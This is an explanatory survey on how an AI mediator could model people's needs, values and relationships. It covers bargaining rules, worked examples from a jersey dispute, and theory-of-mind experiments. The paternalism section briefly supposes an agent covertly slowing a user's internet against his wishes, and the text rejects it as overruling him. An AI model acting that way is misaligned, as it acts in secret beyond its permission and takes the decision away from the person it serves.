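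The psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan developed self-determination theory, which holds that everyone needs autonomy (acting in ways they endorse), competence (being effective at what they do) and relatedness (feeling connected to others) at the same time rather than in sequence. Autonomy is especially relevant to mediation because it depends on how people reach an agreement as well as on its terms. If Ana and Chloe outvote Ben on a rule about internet use, he may resist it even if he would happily have proposed it himself.

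The Chilean economist Manfred Max-Neef also rejected the idea that needs form a hierarchy. He held that fundamental needs are "finite, few and classifiable" (quoted in EnvJustice, 2012) and listed nine: subsistence, protection, affection, understanding, participation, idleness, creation, identity and freedom. In his theory, the needs are the same across cultures, but the means of meeting them, which he called satisfiers, vary. Food, for example, is a satisfier of the need for subsistence. Some satisfiers meet several needs at once, while others give only a passing feeling of having met one. Most people don't separate needs from satisfiers when they talk. In *The typicality effect in basic needs*, participants judged water, food, air and shelter to be better examples of basic needs than entertainment, art or religion. So when Ben says he "needs" the internet at night, a mediator should ask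 what he needs it for.

Ben may watch videos because midnight is the only time when nobody is telling him what to do. If so, a free hour earlier in the evening might serve him as well. If he watches them with a friend abroad, switching off the internet would make him lose the friendship as well as the entertainment. Distinguishing needs from satisfiers therefore helps a mediator find options that nobody has suggested. The distinction is less useful for prediction, since almost anything Ben does would meet some need on the list, and the list doesn't show how much sleep he would give up for a friendship.

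### Values

People who share the same needs still give them different weights, and theories of value are attempts to describe these differences. Schwartz's theory arranges ten basic values in a circle: self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence and universalism (concern for all people and for nature). Neighbouring values reflect similar motives and tend to go together, while values on opposite sides tend to conflict. For example, someone who cares unusually strongly about security will probably care less about stimulation. An agent that knows little about a person can therefore use their answer about one value to guess their answers about others.

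In *ValuePilot*, Luo, Lam and colleagues (2025) tested whether ratings of this kind help predict choices. They asked 40 people how much they cared about curiosity, energy, security, happiness, intimacy and fairness, then had them rank possible actions in domestic scenes. Their program predicted a person's first choice 46 per cent of the time when it used the ratings and 32 per cent when it ignored them. The best language model they tested reached 35 per cent with the same ratings. But participants ranked the actions according to their values, so the study partly measured whether they answered consistently.

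A rating also doesn't show what someone means by a word such as "honesty". *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) adopts the philosopher Charles Taylor's definition of values as criteria for choosing that are not merely instrumental. Someone picking a restaurant for a reunion with a close friend will check that it is open and may also look for somewhere intimate. Only intimacy reflects a value, because being open is just a condition for having the meal.

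A chatbot running on the language model GPT-4 finds such criteria by interviewing people about what they pay attention to when they make a choice. Participants in the trial discussed how an AI should answer one of three questions, including one from a Christian girl considering an abortion. If someone replied with a slogan, the chatbot asked what good it protects, when they had lived by it, or whom they admire for living by it. The chatbot removed criteria that were only a means to something else and wrote the rest on a "values card", which the participant could edit.

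GPT-4 then wrote short stories in which a character moves from one participant's value to another's, and participants judged whether the character had become wiser. If most participants agreed that the character had, the researchers drew an arrow from the first value to the second. They ranked the values in the resulting "moral graph" with PageRank, the method Google first used to rank web pages. Being judged wiser than another value counts for more if that value was itself judged wiser than others.

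The trial involved 500 Americans, chosen to match the population by age, sex and politics, and took a median of 15 minutes. Some 97 per cent of participants ended up with a values card, 89 per cent felt well represented, and 89 per cent thought the final graph was fair even if their own value didn't win. GPT-4 wrote the stories to make each change look like a gain in wisdom, so some of the agreement about which values are wiser may reflect good storytelling. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that the method is open to bias from the model. Feeling well represented also doesn't show that a card would predict its owner's behaviour.

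In such an interview, Ben might say that he looks for moments when he and his friend laugh at the same thing, and for mornings when he has the energy to cook. The late videos serve the first value but undermine the second. Knowing this would help a mediator predict that he would welcome a weekly call at nine, even though he has never had that option before.

### Preferences as evidence of reasons

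Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that people construct preferences from values, norms and other reasons, so preferences are only evidence of what people care about. They propose modelling a decision in three stages. A person evaluates the options by several standards, weighs those standards for the occasion if they can, and then decides. At midnight Ben might judge another video amusing, bad for his sleep and inconsiderate to Ana, and give most weight to amusement. At breakfast he weighs the same judgements differently. His preferences contradict each other even though he has held the same values throughout. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that people often act from habit without going through these stages, and habit may describe Ben's nights better.

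In December 2025 several of the same researchers, with others, proposed "thick models of value" in *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025). They object that records of choices mix values with addiction, social pressure and passing fads. Someone who puts a career before relationships looks the same in the data whether the cause is ambition or pressure from others. Written principles don't solve this either, because they can be interpreted in conflicting ways. If a student asks for the answers to a take-home exam, a machine told to "be helpful" could justify giving them, refusing, or explaining the ideas instead.

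A thick model limits what can count as a value or norm while leaving people to decide which ones to hold. Edelman and colleagues describe four ways to do this:

- **Restrict the subject or format**, as Klingefjord and colleagues do when they leave out instrumental criteria.
- **Require a link to real life**, for example by counting a rule as a norm only if a community accepts or practises it.
- **Check that it works widely.** Honesty, for example, is useful to many people in many situations.
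- **Require an improvement on an earlier value.** If honesty conflicts with tact, respect for the listener may explain when each should come first.

Edelman and colleagues say this approach is still mostly theoretical, with few working systems. Their main example is the moral graph, which three of them built.

Preferentists can reply that a richer model of preferences would handle all these cases. Economists already propose setting aside choices people make under addiction, or using "laundered" preferences, which are corrected for bias. A model can also let preferences vary with context and depend on what other people want. It could then represent how Ben's preferences differ between midnight and breakfast, and how much weight he gives to Ana's sleep.

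Edelman and colleagues answer that somebody still has to decide what counts as full information or a distorting condition, and can't do so from preferences. Even choosing which questions to ask requires some idea of values. To find out whether Ben has integrity, an interviewer has to know that conflicts between truth and kindness are relevant. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues add that people's preferences sometimes change without their becoming better informed, such as when someone learns to want less under oppression, so more information would not show which preferences to serve.

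This is a good reply about what a machine should serve, though thick models also need outside judgements, such as which criteria are merely instrumental. Their advantage is that they make those judgements explicit, so people can dispute them. The preferentist's defence is stronger for predicting behaviour, because a machine can forecast Ben's nights and Chloe's café visits without deciding which preferences to serve.

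### Norms and roles

Ana and Ben can settle their dispute over noise without establishing what Ben really wants. If everyone in the flat wears headphones after eleven, Ana can sleep whether or not Ben gives up the videos. In *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing … quilt*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) argue that whole societies manage disagreement this way. They reject the assumption that people with enough time, information and reasoning ability would eventually agree on one ethics. Rival legislators can pass laws because they follow the same procedures, and someone who loses in court may accept the ruling because they consider the process valid. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) similarly holds that societies function despite deep disagreements that no argument can resolve.

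On this view, an agent should learn which rules apply in a particular setting, how they change and how people enforce them. A mildly offensive joke might suit a comedy-writing assistant but not a technical support one, even if both run on the same model. Leibo and colleagues accept that better information can resolve some disputes, for example if Ben learned that Ana gets up at five, and that rules can last because of coercion, self-interest or inertia. Chloe may keep to the quiet hours only because she is afraid of Ana, so a mediator can use the rule to predict her behaviour but shouldn't treat her compliance as consent.

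Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think an AI system should itself follow norms suited to its role, and that the people it affects should negotiate those norms. They point out that this already happens to some extent, since the people who rate a language model's answers usually judge whether an answer is helpful or harmless, rather than whether they would personally enjoy it. In their account, a good assistant admits uncertainty about what a person wants, and helps with hard choices without pretending to know the best option. It lets the person's values change without manipulating them, and takes other people's interests into account. It still has to learn each user's preferences, but satisfying them isn't its only aim.

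### The charge of paternalism

A machine that distinguishes Ben's values from his choices might overrule him for his own good. It could also misjudge those values. Perhaps he enjoys his nights and says he regrets them only because people expect him to. Edelman and colleagues accept that a system which infers "true" values without principled limits may project arbitrary interpretations onto people, but add that one which follows every expressed wish will reinforce impulses that people later reject. Following Ben's choices isn't entirely neutral either, if the video app's designers built it to keep him watching.

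They respond by restricting only the form of values and letting people inspect and challenge what the machine has recorded. But rules about form can affect content. Klingefjord and colleagues' interview can start from "Abortion is murder" and end with a card about how to advise someone. A sincere believer could object that the original statement was the value and that the interview replaced it with something milder. However, participants whose first answers were more ideological felt as well represented as the others, which suggests that few of them would have made this objection.

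It also helps to separate what an agent believes about Ben from what it is allowed to do. The agent can record that he would probably be happier with more sleep, and how sure it is, while leaving the decision to him. If Ben asks the agent on a Sunday afternoon to turn off the internet in his room at midnight, and can cancel this with a day's notice, the agent is holding him to his own plan. If it secretly slows his connection because it expects him to be grateful later, it is overruling him, even if he does turn out to be grateful. Asking him to wear headphones is not paternalistic, because the purpose is to let Ana sleep.

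## Theory: turning two parties' goals into a proposal

A mediator who knows what each person in a dispute wants still has to work out what to propose. Many agreements may be possible, some worse for everybody than others, and the parties have reasons to exaggerate. Bargaining theory offers exact ways to compare agreements if someone can put numbers on what the parties want.

### Positions and interests

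Teachers of negotiation distinguish a position, which is what someone demands, from an interest, which is the reason for the demand. Ana's demand for silence after ten is a position, and her need for sleep is the interest behind it. *Positional Bargaining Pitfalls*, a guide from the Program on Negotiation at Harvard Law School, uses the classic example of two sisters arguing over an orange. One wants the rind for a cake and the other wants the juice. Cutting the orange in half would give each sister only half of what she wants, but if they explain their reasons, one can take all the rind and the other all the juice.

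In most disputes both sides want some of the same things, so neither can get everything it wants. Both can still gain if each gives way on what matters less to it. An agreement is Pareto efficient if no other available agreement would make one party better off without making the other worse off. If one sister wants an orange's rind and the other wants its juice, cutting the orange in half is not Pareto efficient, because both would do better if one took all the rind and the other took all the juice.

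### The disputed jersey

*KODIS* (Hale, Rakshit and colleagues, 2025) is a collection of thousands of typed arguments over one invented online purchase, from 4,061 participants in more than 75 countries. The buyer ordered a basketball jersey for a sick nephew and believes the seller sent the wrong one. The seller says the listing was accurate and all sales were final. Each has posted a bad review of the other. The researchers gave them different versions of events so that they would disagree about the facts.

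Before the argument, participants divided 100 points among four issues to show how much each mattered. Hale and Gratch (2026), in *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, took the average buyer's points from KODIS and reported the average for the people who played the seller in their own experiment:

| Issue | Buyer | Seller |
|---|---|---|
| Refund | 57 for a full refund | 38.9 for no refund |
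| Buyer's review | 14 for keeping it | 30.3 for its removal |
| Seller's review | 16 for its removal | 15.7 for keeping it |
| Apology | 13 for receiving one | 15.1 for receiving one |

A partial refund gives each side half its points for that issue. Neither side loses points for apologising, although a real seller might feel that apologising means admitting fraud. Under this scoring, both sides should apologise, which leaves 12 possible deals on the other issues.

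Both parties do better with a full refund in exchange for removing only the buyer's review (70 points for the buyer and 61.1 for the seller) than with the obvious compromise, a partial refund with both reviews left up (55.5 and 50.25). The compromise is therefore not Pareto efficient. Seven of the 12 deals are Pareto efficient, so a mediator needs a further rule to choose among them.

### Three rules for choosing a deal

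The table shows five of the 12 deals, all with mutual apologies. For now, assume that both sides score 0 if either walks away.

| Refund | Reviews removed | Buyer | Seller | Total | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | Both | 86 | 45.4 | 131.4 | 3,904 |
| Full | Buyer's only | 70 | 61.1 | 131.1 | 4,277 |
| Partial | Both | 57.5 | 64.85 | 122.35 | 3,729 |
| Partial | Buyer's only | 41.5 | 80.55 | 122.05 | 3,343 |
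| None | Both | 29 | 84.3 | 113.3 | 2,445 |

One rule is to choose the proposal with the highest combined score. This settles each issue in favour of whoever gave it more points, so the buyer gets a full refund and both reviews come down, which gives the buyer 86 points and the seller 45.4. The seller's review comes down because the buyer gave that issue 16 points and the seller gave it 15.7. The seller, who already has the lower score, therefore loses another 15.7 points because of a difference of 0.3.

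Adding the scores also assumes that a point is worth the same to both people. In KODIS each point earned a bonus of three cents, so the total measures the pair's combined bonus, but three cents may matter more to one of them. If the mediator counted each of the seller's points as 1.5 of the buyer's, the agreement with the highest total would include no refund.

The Nash bargaining rule picks the greatest product of gains, where a gain is a party's score minus what they would get by walking away. It leaves the seller's review up, for scores of 70 and 61.1. Removing that review would raise the buyer's score by 23 per cent but cut the seller's by 26 per cent, so the product would fall. As the mathematician John Nash showed in *The Bargaining Problem* in 1950, this is the only rule that meets four conditions:

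- No other deal is better for one party without being worse for the other.
- Parties in identical positions get equal gains.
- Measuring one party's utility in different units doesn't change the deal.
- Removing options that the rule did not choose doesn't change the deal.

The condition about units is useful when a machine learns a separate preference model for each person, because the models' scores have no common scale.

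A mediator could instead pick the deal in which the worse-off party does best. This greatest-minimum rule leads to the same deal as Nash's here, with 70 points for the buyer and 61.1 for the seller, but the two rules would differ if the seller could refund any amount. Nash's rule would still give a full refund, while the greatest-minimum rule would give a refund of about 91 per cent, leaving both people with 64.7 points. The buyer would have 5.3 fewer points and the seller 3.6 more, so whether the smaller refund is an improvement depends on how much one values equality. Mathematics can't settle that question, so a mediator who presents one rule's result as the fair deal has made a moral choice for the parties.

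### Walking away

A party's walk-away point is the worst deal they should accept. A report by the Program on Negotiation advises finding it by listing what the party could do if the talks fail, working out the value of each option, and judging offers against the best one.

The original KODIS study paid each participant 70 cents if either walked away, equal to about 23 points. With that fallback and the average weights, the Nash rule selects the same deal as before. But in the story, the seller already has the buyer's money. If the talks failed and nothing else happened, the seller would keep it and both reviews would stay up, which is worth 54.6 points to the seller and 14 to the buyer. The seller should then refuse the greatest-total deal, which gives the seller only 45.4 points. The Nash rule would instead select a partial refund with only the buyer's review removed, which gives the buyer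 41.5 points and the seller 80.55.

The Nash rule therefore gives more to whoever has less to lose if there is no deal, however they came to be in that position. If the seller did send the wrong jersey, they get a better deal because they are holding money they should have returned. The buyer could improve their position by finding an alternative, such as asking the bank to reverse the payment. A mediator needs to know about such options to predict what each side will accept.

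About 18 per cent of KODIS disputes ended with someone walking away, compared with 3.5 per cent in a similar exercise where people bargained without a grievance. Those who walked away got 70 cents when a good deal could have paid up to three dollars, which suggests that the points left out something they cared about. One participant wanted to keep a bad review up because "He's a crook and will defraud others". Someone with that motive might prefer no deal to one that silences them, even if they earn less. A mediator who knew the motive could suggest rewriting the review to warn others about the listing without calling the seller a thief.

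### Measuring the room for a trade

Hale and colleagues measure how far two people's priorities differ with a number called integrative potential. It treats each person's points as an arrow in four dimensions, one for each issue, and subtracts from 1 the cosine of the angle between the arrows:

IP = 1 − (B · S) / (|B| × |S|).

B · S is the sum of the products of the two people's points on each issue, which is 57 × 38.9 + 14 × 30.3 + 16 × 15.7 + 13 × 15.1 = 3,089. The lengths |B| and |S|, which are the square roots of the sums of squared points, are 62.2 and 53.9. The cosine is about 0.92, so the integrative potential is about 0.08, close to the minimum of 0. The average buyer and seller both care most about the refund, which limits what they can trade.

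Some pairs have more to gain than the averages suggest. The points that sellers gave to avoiding a refund had a mean of 38.9 and a standard deviation of 20.4, so many sellers were far from the mean. A seller who gave 70 points to removing the buyer's review and 10 to each other issue would have an integrative potential of about 0.59 with the average buyer. A full refund with both reviews removed would give that buyer 86 points and the seller 80. Integrative potential also misses some gains, because it treats the apology as something to trade although both people can receive one.

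### Reasons to lie

All these calculations assume that the mediator knows the real points. Suppose the average seller instead claims to give 60 points to avoiding a refund, 20 to removing the buyer's review, 10 to keeping their own and 10 to an apology. Under the greatest-total rule, the buyer now gets no refund, because the seller's 60 exceeds the buyer's 57. Measured by the seller's real points, the lie raises the seller's score from 45.4 to 84.3. The buyer's score falls from 86 to 29, so their combined score falls by 18.1.

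The Nash rule limits the damage from this lie. It selects a partial refund and the removal of both reviews, which gives the seller a real score of 64.85 instead of 61.1. But a seller who knew the buyer's points could gain more by claiming 60, 18, 21 and 1, in the same order. The rule would then select a partial refund and keep the seller's review up, for a real score of 80.55.

Paying people according to the points they state doesn't guarantee honesty either. It gives them a reason to pursue those points in the argument, but a seller who expects to get an apology easily could earn more by putting all 100 points on it. Honest people may also change their minds. Hale and Gratch asked participants to state their preferences again afterwards, and the two sets of answers correlated only moderately (0.58 on average).

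Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that in one basic kind of bargaining no procedure can fully remove the problem. A seller owns a single object, a buyer may want it, and they can exchange money. Each knows what the object is worth to them but not to the other, and the possible values overlap, so neither can be sure that a sale makes sense. The theorem says that no procedure can meet all of these conditions at once:

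- Each party does best by being honest if the other is honest.
- Neither party expects to lose by taking part.
- No outsider adds money.
- The object changes hands whenever the buyer values it more, and only then.

The theorem also covers haggling, sealed offers and every other procedure that lets people refuse to take part. Whatever strategies people settle on, a coordinator could ask for their true values, work out how they would have acted under those strategies, and impose the same result. If anyone could do better by lying to the coordinator, their original strategy would not have been their best one.

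Suppose a buyer and a seller each value an object at an amount equally likely to be anything from $0 to $100. To make honesty worthwhile for both, an efficient procedure has to give each of them an average of $16.67, which is the whole average gain from trade. Together they would receive twice what trade produces, so an outsider would have to supply the other $16.67. Without that money, the best possible procedure allows a sale only when the buyer values the object at least $25 more than the seller does.

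In one procedure that achieves this, both people name a price at the same time, and if the buyer's price is higher, they trade at the midpoint. A seller who values the object at $30 will ask for $45, and a buyer who values it at $50 will offer about $41.67, so they miss a sale that would have gained them $20 in total. The procedure still captures about 84 per cent of the possible gains on average, so quite good results are possible despite the theorem.

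The jersey dispute has four issues and no payments beyond the refund, so the theorem doesn't apply to it directly. More complicated bargains can be easier. *Efficient Mechanisms for Multi‐Asset Bilateral Trading* (Figueroa and Skreta, 2026) studies two people bargaining over two assets that are worth more together. It finds that honest and efficient trade can be possible if each person owns one asset, because each gains a lot from completing the pair, but is impossible again if one person owns both. *Efficient Bilateral Trade* (Garratt and Pycia, 2014) keeps the single object but drops the assumption that money is worth the same to people however much they have. It finds that efficient trade is possible if people's private information doesn't affect their preferences too strongly.

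### How a bond changes the sum

If the buyer and seller of the jersey were friends rather than strangers, each might add to their own score some fraction w of the other's. Removing the buyer's review lowers the buyer's score by 14 points and raises the seller's by 30.3, so a buyer with w above 0.46 would remove it without asking for a concession. A seller with w above 0.68 would give the refund. If both had a w of 1, they would both want the highest combined score and have nothing to bargain over.

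One-sided concern can hurt the person who has it. If the buyer's w is 0.5 and the seller's is 0, including the buyer's concern in the Nash rule changes the proposal from a full refund to a partial one, and the buyer's own points fall from 70 to 41.5. This happens because the seller's points count twice, once for the seller and once through the buyer. A mediator can avoid this by asking what each person wants for themselves before asking what they would give up for the other.

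People who expect to meet again have a further reason to be honest. Under the greatest-total rule, the seller gets 45.4 points for honesty and 84.3 for the lie. Suppose the buyer always discovers the lie and never deals with the seller again, while each honest deal is followed by a fixed chance of another dispute like this one. Honesty then gives the seller more points on average if that chance is above about 46 per cent. For roommates the chance is well above that, but lies are harder to discover, since Ana can't check how much Ben really minds using headphones.

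### When to model the other side's mind

A mediator who knows both sets of points can calculate a deal without reasoning further about anyone's beliefs. In *A Causal Model of Theory of Mind in Conflict for Artificial Intelligence*, Gurney (2026) asks when an agent in a conflict should make the effort to reason about the other side's mind. Gurney cites earlier negotiation simulations in which reasoning about what others think you think helped in unpredictable settings but did harm in simple ones.

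The model is a diagram of causes. It starts from four facts: how complex the conflict is, how much information the parties don't share, whether an exact solution exists, and how sophisticated the agent is. These influence what the agent observes, whether it believes there is a solution, whether it can find one, and how capable it thinks the opponent is. The agent starts reasoning about the opponent's mind when

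λ₁ × IA + λ₂ × (1 − AT) + λ₃ × |RS − 1| > θ.

IA is the amount of unshared information, AT is how far the agent can work out a solution, and RS is the agent's sophistication divided by its estimate of the opponent's. The λs are weights and θ is a threshold. In the jersey dispute, a mediator who didn't know the points would have a high IA and a low AT, which both favour reasoning about minds. The agent then decides whether to accept the conclusions, and is more likely to accept them if the signals are strong, the agent is sophisticated and the conflict is simple. The model's final outcome is how accurately the agent understands the opponent, since people often act against what they know.

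The formula doesn't quite match Gurney's description. Gurney says that without unshared information there is nothing to reason about, but the formula adds IA to the other terms, so the sum can exceed the threshold even when IA is zero. Gurney acknowledges this and leaves the choice between adding and multiplying to future research. Gurney also treats an RS of 1 as accurate calibration, although it only means the agent thinks the opponent is its equal, which may be wrong.

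*The Theory of Mind Utility* (Gurney and Marsella, 2026) proposes that an agent work out a person's beliefs from what they have seen and heard, in what order, from whom, and how far they trust each source. If Sam sees a closed bag labelled "chocolate", she will believe it contains chocolate, unless a friend she trusts has told her it holds popcorn. A mediator could do the same in the jersey dispute by reconstructing what each side read in the listing. In one KODIS dialogue, the buyer accuses the seller of changing the website after the sale, which would explain why two honest people remember different listings.

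In Gurney and Marsella's method, the agent scores several accounts of what a person believes by how well each explains the person's behaviour. One version combines the scores into a confidence level, so two accounts scoring 0.6 and 0.5 give 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. Gurney and Marsella point out that this is confidence that the behaviour makes sense, and the highest-scoring account may still be wrong. A mediator who took 0.8 as confidence in that account could accuse the seller of fraud when a misunderstanding explained the dispute almost as well.

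Nobody has yet tested the causal model in an experiment or simulation, and Gurney sets no values for its weights or thresholds. Gurney plans to use simulations to test whether an agent that follows the model can understand others as accurately as existing methods do, with less reasoning. Gurney and Marsella wrote a working program for their method, which shows that its definitions are consistent enough to run, but they have not compared its conclusions with what real people believed.

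## Psychology experiments on reading goals and relationships

Researchers can test a formal account of how people read each other by showing the same scene to people and to a computer model, then comparing the two sets of answers about what the characters want or believe. The model contains shared assumptions of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann described, and the experiment checks whether people's judgments follow from them. The characters are usually invented, so most of these studies have no true answer, and a good score means only that the model agrees with people.

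Researchers usually report the agreement as a correlation, r, between the model's predictions and people's average ratings. The correlation is 1 if the two rise and fall together perfectly and 0 if they are unrelated. A model whose ratings were always half of people's would still have a correlation of 1. Averaging also hides disagreement among the participants.

### The food trucks

In *Bayesian Theory of Mind* (2011), Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum showed participants animations of a hungry student crossing a campus. Korean, Lebanese and Mexican food trucks visit the campus, but it has only two parking spots for them. In one animation, the student leaves his office and sees the Korean truck nearby. He walks past it and around a building, finds the Lebanese truck in the far spot, and goes back to the Korean one. Most people conclude that he wanted Mexican food and expected to find it behind the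 building, although no Mexican truck appears.

The model reaches the same conclusion by inverse planning. It considers different combinations of how much the student likes each truck and what he thinks is in the far spot, and assumes that every step takes a little effort and that he learns what is in a spot only when he can see it. Passing the Korean truck makes sense only if he hopes to find something better, and turning back shows that the Lebanese truck wasn't what he hoped for.

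Sixteen participants rated the student's desires and his initial beliefs. The model's correlation with their average ratings across 54 animations was 0.90 for desires and 0.76 for beliefs. For a simpler model, which assumed that the student always knows where every truck is, the correlations were 0.67 and 0.11.

*Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) reported similar figures for 73 scenes (0.91 for desires and 0.78 for beliefs). It also added a tougher comparison, with a set of rules that linked movement directly to mental states, such as "he walks towards it, so he wants it". With ten weights tuned to fit people's answers, the rules did worse on desires (0.62) but about as well on beliefs (0.77).

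A second experiment distinguished between the two approaches. Participants watched someone search for a food cart and had to work out where each cart was without seeing the carts themselves. They knew the person liked Afghan food best, then Burmese, then Colombian, and that the Afghan and Burmese carts might be closed. Suppose the person sees the north spot, walks on until the west spot comes into view, and returns to the north. The Afghan cart must be in the west and closed, because otherwise the person would have gone on to look for it in the east. The Burmese cart must then be in the north. The model's correlation with people's answers was 0.91, compared with 0.61 for the movement rules, which by then needed 48 weights.

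The 0.91 agreement on desires came mostly from differences between seven broad types of scene, such as going straight to the near truck or checking the far spot and coming back. Within a type, the model's predictions for individual scenes were almost unrelated to people's ratings of desire. The 2017 analysis also left out five scenes in which the student took a route that no combination of beliefs and desires could justify. The 2011 analysis kept these scenes, and they produced most of the model's largest errors. People in a quarrel may well act in ways that are just as hard to justify.

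### Helping and hindering

The student with the food trucks cares only about lunch, unlike the friends in the jersey dispute, who also counted each other's gains. Ullman, Baker and colleagues, in *Help or Hinder*, animated a small figure and a large one in a maze containing a flower and a tree. The small figure wants to reach one of the two. The large figure may want the flower or the tree for itself, or it may have a social goal, in which case its reward is

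ρ × (the small figure's expected reward) − (the cost of its own action).

If ρ is positive, the large figure gains when the small one does, so it helps, and if ρ is negative, it hinders. The formula doesn't specify how to help, so the large figure could push the small one along, move a boulder or step aside, depending on the maze.

Twenty adults judged 96 clips. The inverse planning model's correlation with their judgments was 0.83, slightly higher than the 0.77 of a model that used ten visual cues, such as the distance between the figures. But the cue model was much worse at distinguishing helping from hindering, with a correlation of 0.44 against 0.73 for inverse planning. It also transferred badly: its correlation fell to 0.42 when Ullman and colleagues fitted it to scenes without boulders and tested it on scenes with them.

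In one clip, the small figure is about to enter the room with the flower when the large figure nudges it one step forward, then goes to the tree. People took the nudge as strong evidence of helping, but under the model it was not, because the small figure would have arrived anyway and the nudge took effort. People seem to give credit for a gesture even when it achieves little, and a mediator should remember this if one roommate has made a small concession that does little practical good.

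Netanyahu, Shu and colleagues (2021), in *PHASE*, made 500 longer animations in which two shapes move, push objects and see only what is in front of them. Each shape has a social weight of 1, 0 or −1. A shape with a weight of 1 drops its own goal and pursues the other's, one with −1 tries to prevent the other's goal, and one with 0 minds its own business. Because the researchers set these weights and goals, PHASE has correct answers, and they could score people as well as programs:

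| | Goal identified | Relationship identified |
|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 99% |
| Inverse planning | 87% | 88% |
| Neural network for group activities | 41% | 77% |
| Neural network for relations between people | 49% | 61% |

The relationship could be friendly, neutral or adversarial. The inverse-planning program also predicted where the shapes would be over the next five seconds, with roughly half the error of two neural networks. Its errors were larger when the shapes were helping or opposing each other than when they ignored each other. However, the program had a big advantage because it contained the same planner and physics engine that had produced the animations, and nobody has the equivalent for real roommates. When three people, rather than the planner, steered the shapes by keyboard, viewers still identified 97 per cent of the goals but only 92 per cent of the relationships.

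### How much one person values another

A weight on another person's welfare can also take values between these extremes. Jern and Kemp (2014), in *Reasoning about social choices and social relationships*, write Alice's total utility as

U = w_A × u_A ± w_B × u_B,

where u_A and u_B are what Alice and Bob get directly, and the weights w_A and w_B add up to 1. The sign is plus for friends and minus for enemies. For strangers it can be either, but Alice puts more weight on herself than on Bob.

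In an experiment by Jern and Kemp, Alice picks one of two candies and both she and Bob receive it. Eighty participants learned three of four facts and judged the fourth: Alice's favourite candy, what she thinks Bob likes, her choice, or her relationship with Bob. If both like the first candy and Alice picks the second, for example, the model favours "enemies", because a wish to deny Bob the candy he likes is the best explanation for Alice giving up the one she likes. The model's correlation with people's answers was 0.91, compared with 0.71 for a version that treated all relationships alike. The correlation rose to 0.96 when Jern and Kemp added further assumptions, including that friends care more about each other's enjoyment than about their own.

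*Rational inferences about social valuation* (Quillien, Tooby and Cosmides, 2023) tested whether people can estimate such a weight from very little evidence. Participants saw two choices by an imagined acquaintance and predicted five more. Suppose she lets you have $31 rather than taking $12 for herself. If w is again the weight she gives your gains, then 31w is probably more than 12, so w is probably above 0.39. She would give up $27 for you to have $30 only if w were above 0.9, so you can't be sure whether she would. Across two studies with 200 Americans, people's predictions matched those of a model that made the best use of the evidence that probability theory allows.

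Quillien and colleagues also asked participants how angry they felt. Every selfish acquaintance took a total of $60 and deprived the participant of $35, but their separate choices implied different weights. One took $1 when the participant could have had $35, which puts w below about 0.03. People were angrier at acquaintances who seemed to value them less, even though the total loss was the same. The anger was presumably mild, because no real money changed hands and participants knew that a computer had generated the acquaintances. Still, the result suggests that Ana's reaction to a noisy night will depend on the reason for the noise. She can infer that Ben gives her sleep almost no weight if he couldn't be bothered to fetch his headphones, but not if he was on the phone to a hospital.

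### Intimacy as a cost

A welfare weight leaves out part of what a relationship does. Two colleagues may want each other to succeed and still refuse to share a toothbrush. Chen, Thomas and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships*, treat the relationship as part of the surroundings, like a wall or a long walk, that makes some actions more costly than others. The cost of doing something together is

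cost = effort + discomfort, with discomfort = risk × (1 − I)^γ.

Risk is how far an action exposes people to each other, whoever they are, and I is the intimacy of the relationship, from 0 (formal) to 1 (intimate). The exponent γ sets how quickly intimacy removes discomfort. At an intimacy of 0.5, half the discomfort remains if γ is 1 and a quarter remains if γ is 2. The utility of an action is then

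U = w_v × d × g − w_e × effort − w_d × risk × (1 − I)^γ,

where d is how much the pair want something, g is how fully the action provides it, and the three w's are weights that the researchers fit to people's answers.

What an action reveals about two people depends on what else they could have done. Sharing one burrito suggests less about their relationship if the food truck had only one left. In most earlier experiments, the researchers listed the alternatives themselves. Chen and colleagues instead had a language model, Llama 3.3, generate alternatives for each story, usually two to four. In separate requests, Llama rated all the actions for effort, risk and how fully each met the goal. A probabilistic model then used these ratings to infer whatever the story had left out.

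### Working out the shared burrito

Suppose that Alice and Bob buy one burrito and take turns biting from it. An observer thinks it equally likely that they are colleagues (I = 0.25) or close friends (I = 0.75). To keep the arithmetic simple, let all three weights be 4 and γ be 1. The pair had three options:

- **Leave without eating.** This has no benefit and no cost, so its utility is 0.
- **Fetch a knife and cut the burrito.** This meets the goal without risk. The effort is 0.25 if the knife is near and 0.75 if it is far away.
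- **Bite from the same burrito.** This meets the goal without effort, but the risk is 1.

If they want the burrito somewhat (d = 0.5), eating it is worth 4 × 0.5 = 2. Cutting it with a nearby knife has a utility of 2 − 1 = 1. Biting it causes colleagues 4 × 0.75 = 3 units of discomfort, so its utility for them is 2 − 3 = −1. It causes friends only 1 unit, so its utility for them is 2 − 1 = 1. Under the Boltzmann rule with β = 1, colleagues bite with probability e⁻¹ / (e⁰ + e¹ + e⁻¹) = 0.09, and friends with probability e¹ / (e⁰ + e¹ + e¹) = 0.42. After seeing them bite, the observer's belief that they are friends rises from 0.5 to 0.42 / (0.42 + 0.09) = 0.82.

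The table repeats the calculation for a pair who want the burrito a lot (d = 1) and for a distant knife.

| Desire | Knife | Chance colleagues bite | Chance friends bite | Belief they are friends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Some | Near | 0.09 | 0.42 | 0.82 |
| Some | Far | 0.21 | 0.67 | 0.76 |
| Strong | Near | 0.11 | 0.49 | 0.81 |
| Strong | Far | 0.42 | 0.84 | 0.67 |

Biting shared food instead of cutting it is weaker evidence of friendship when the people are hungry and the knife is far away, since that could also explain the biting. Hunger alone weakens the evidence little, because hungry colleagues would use a knife if one were nearby.

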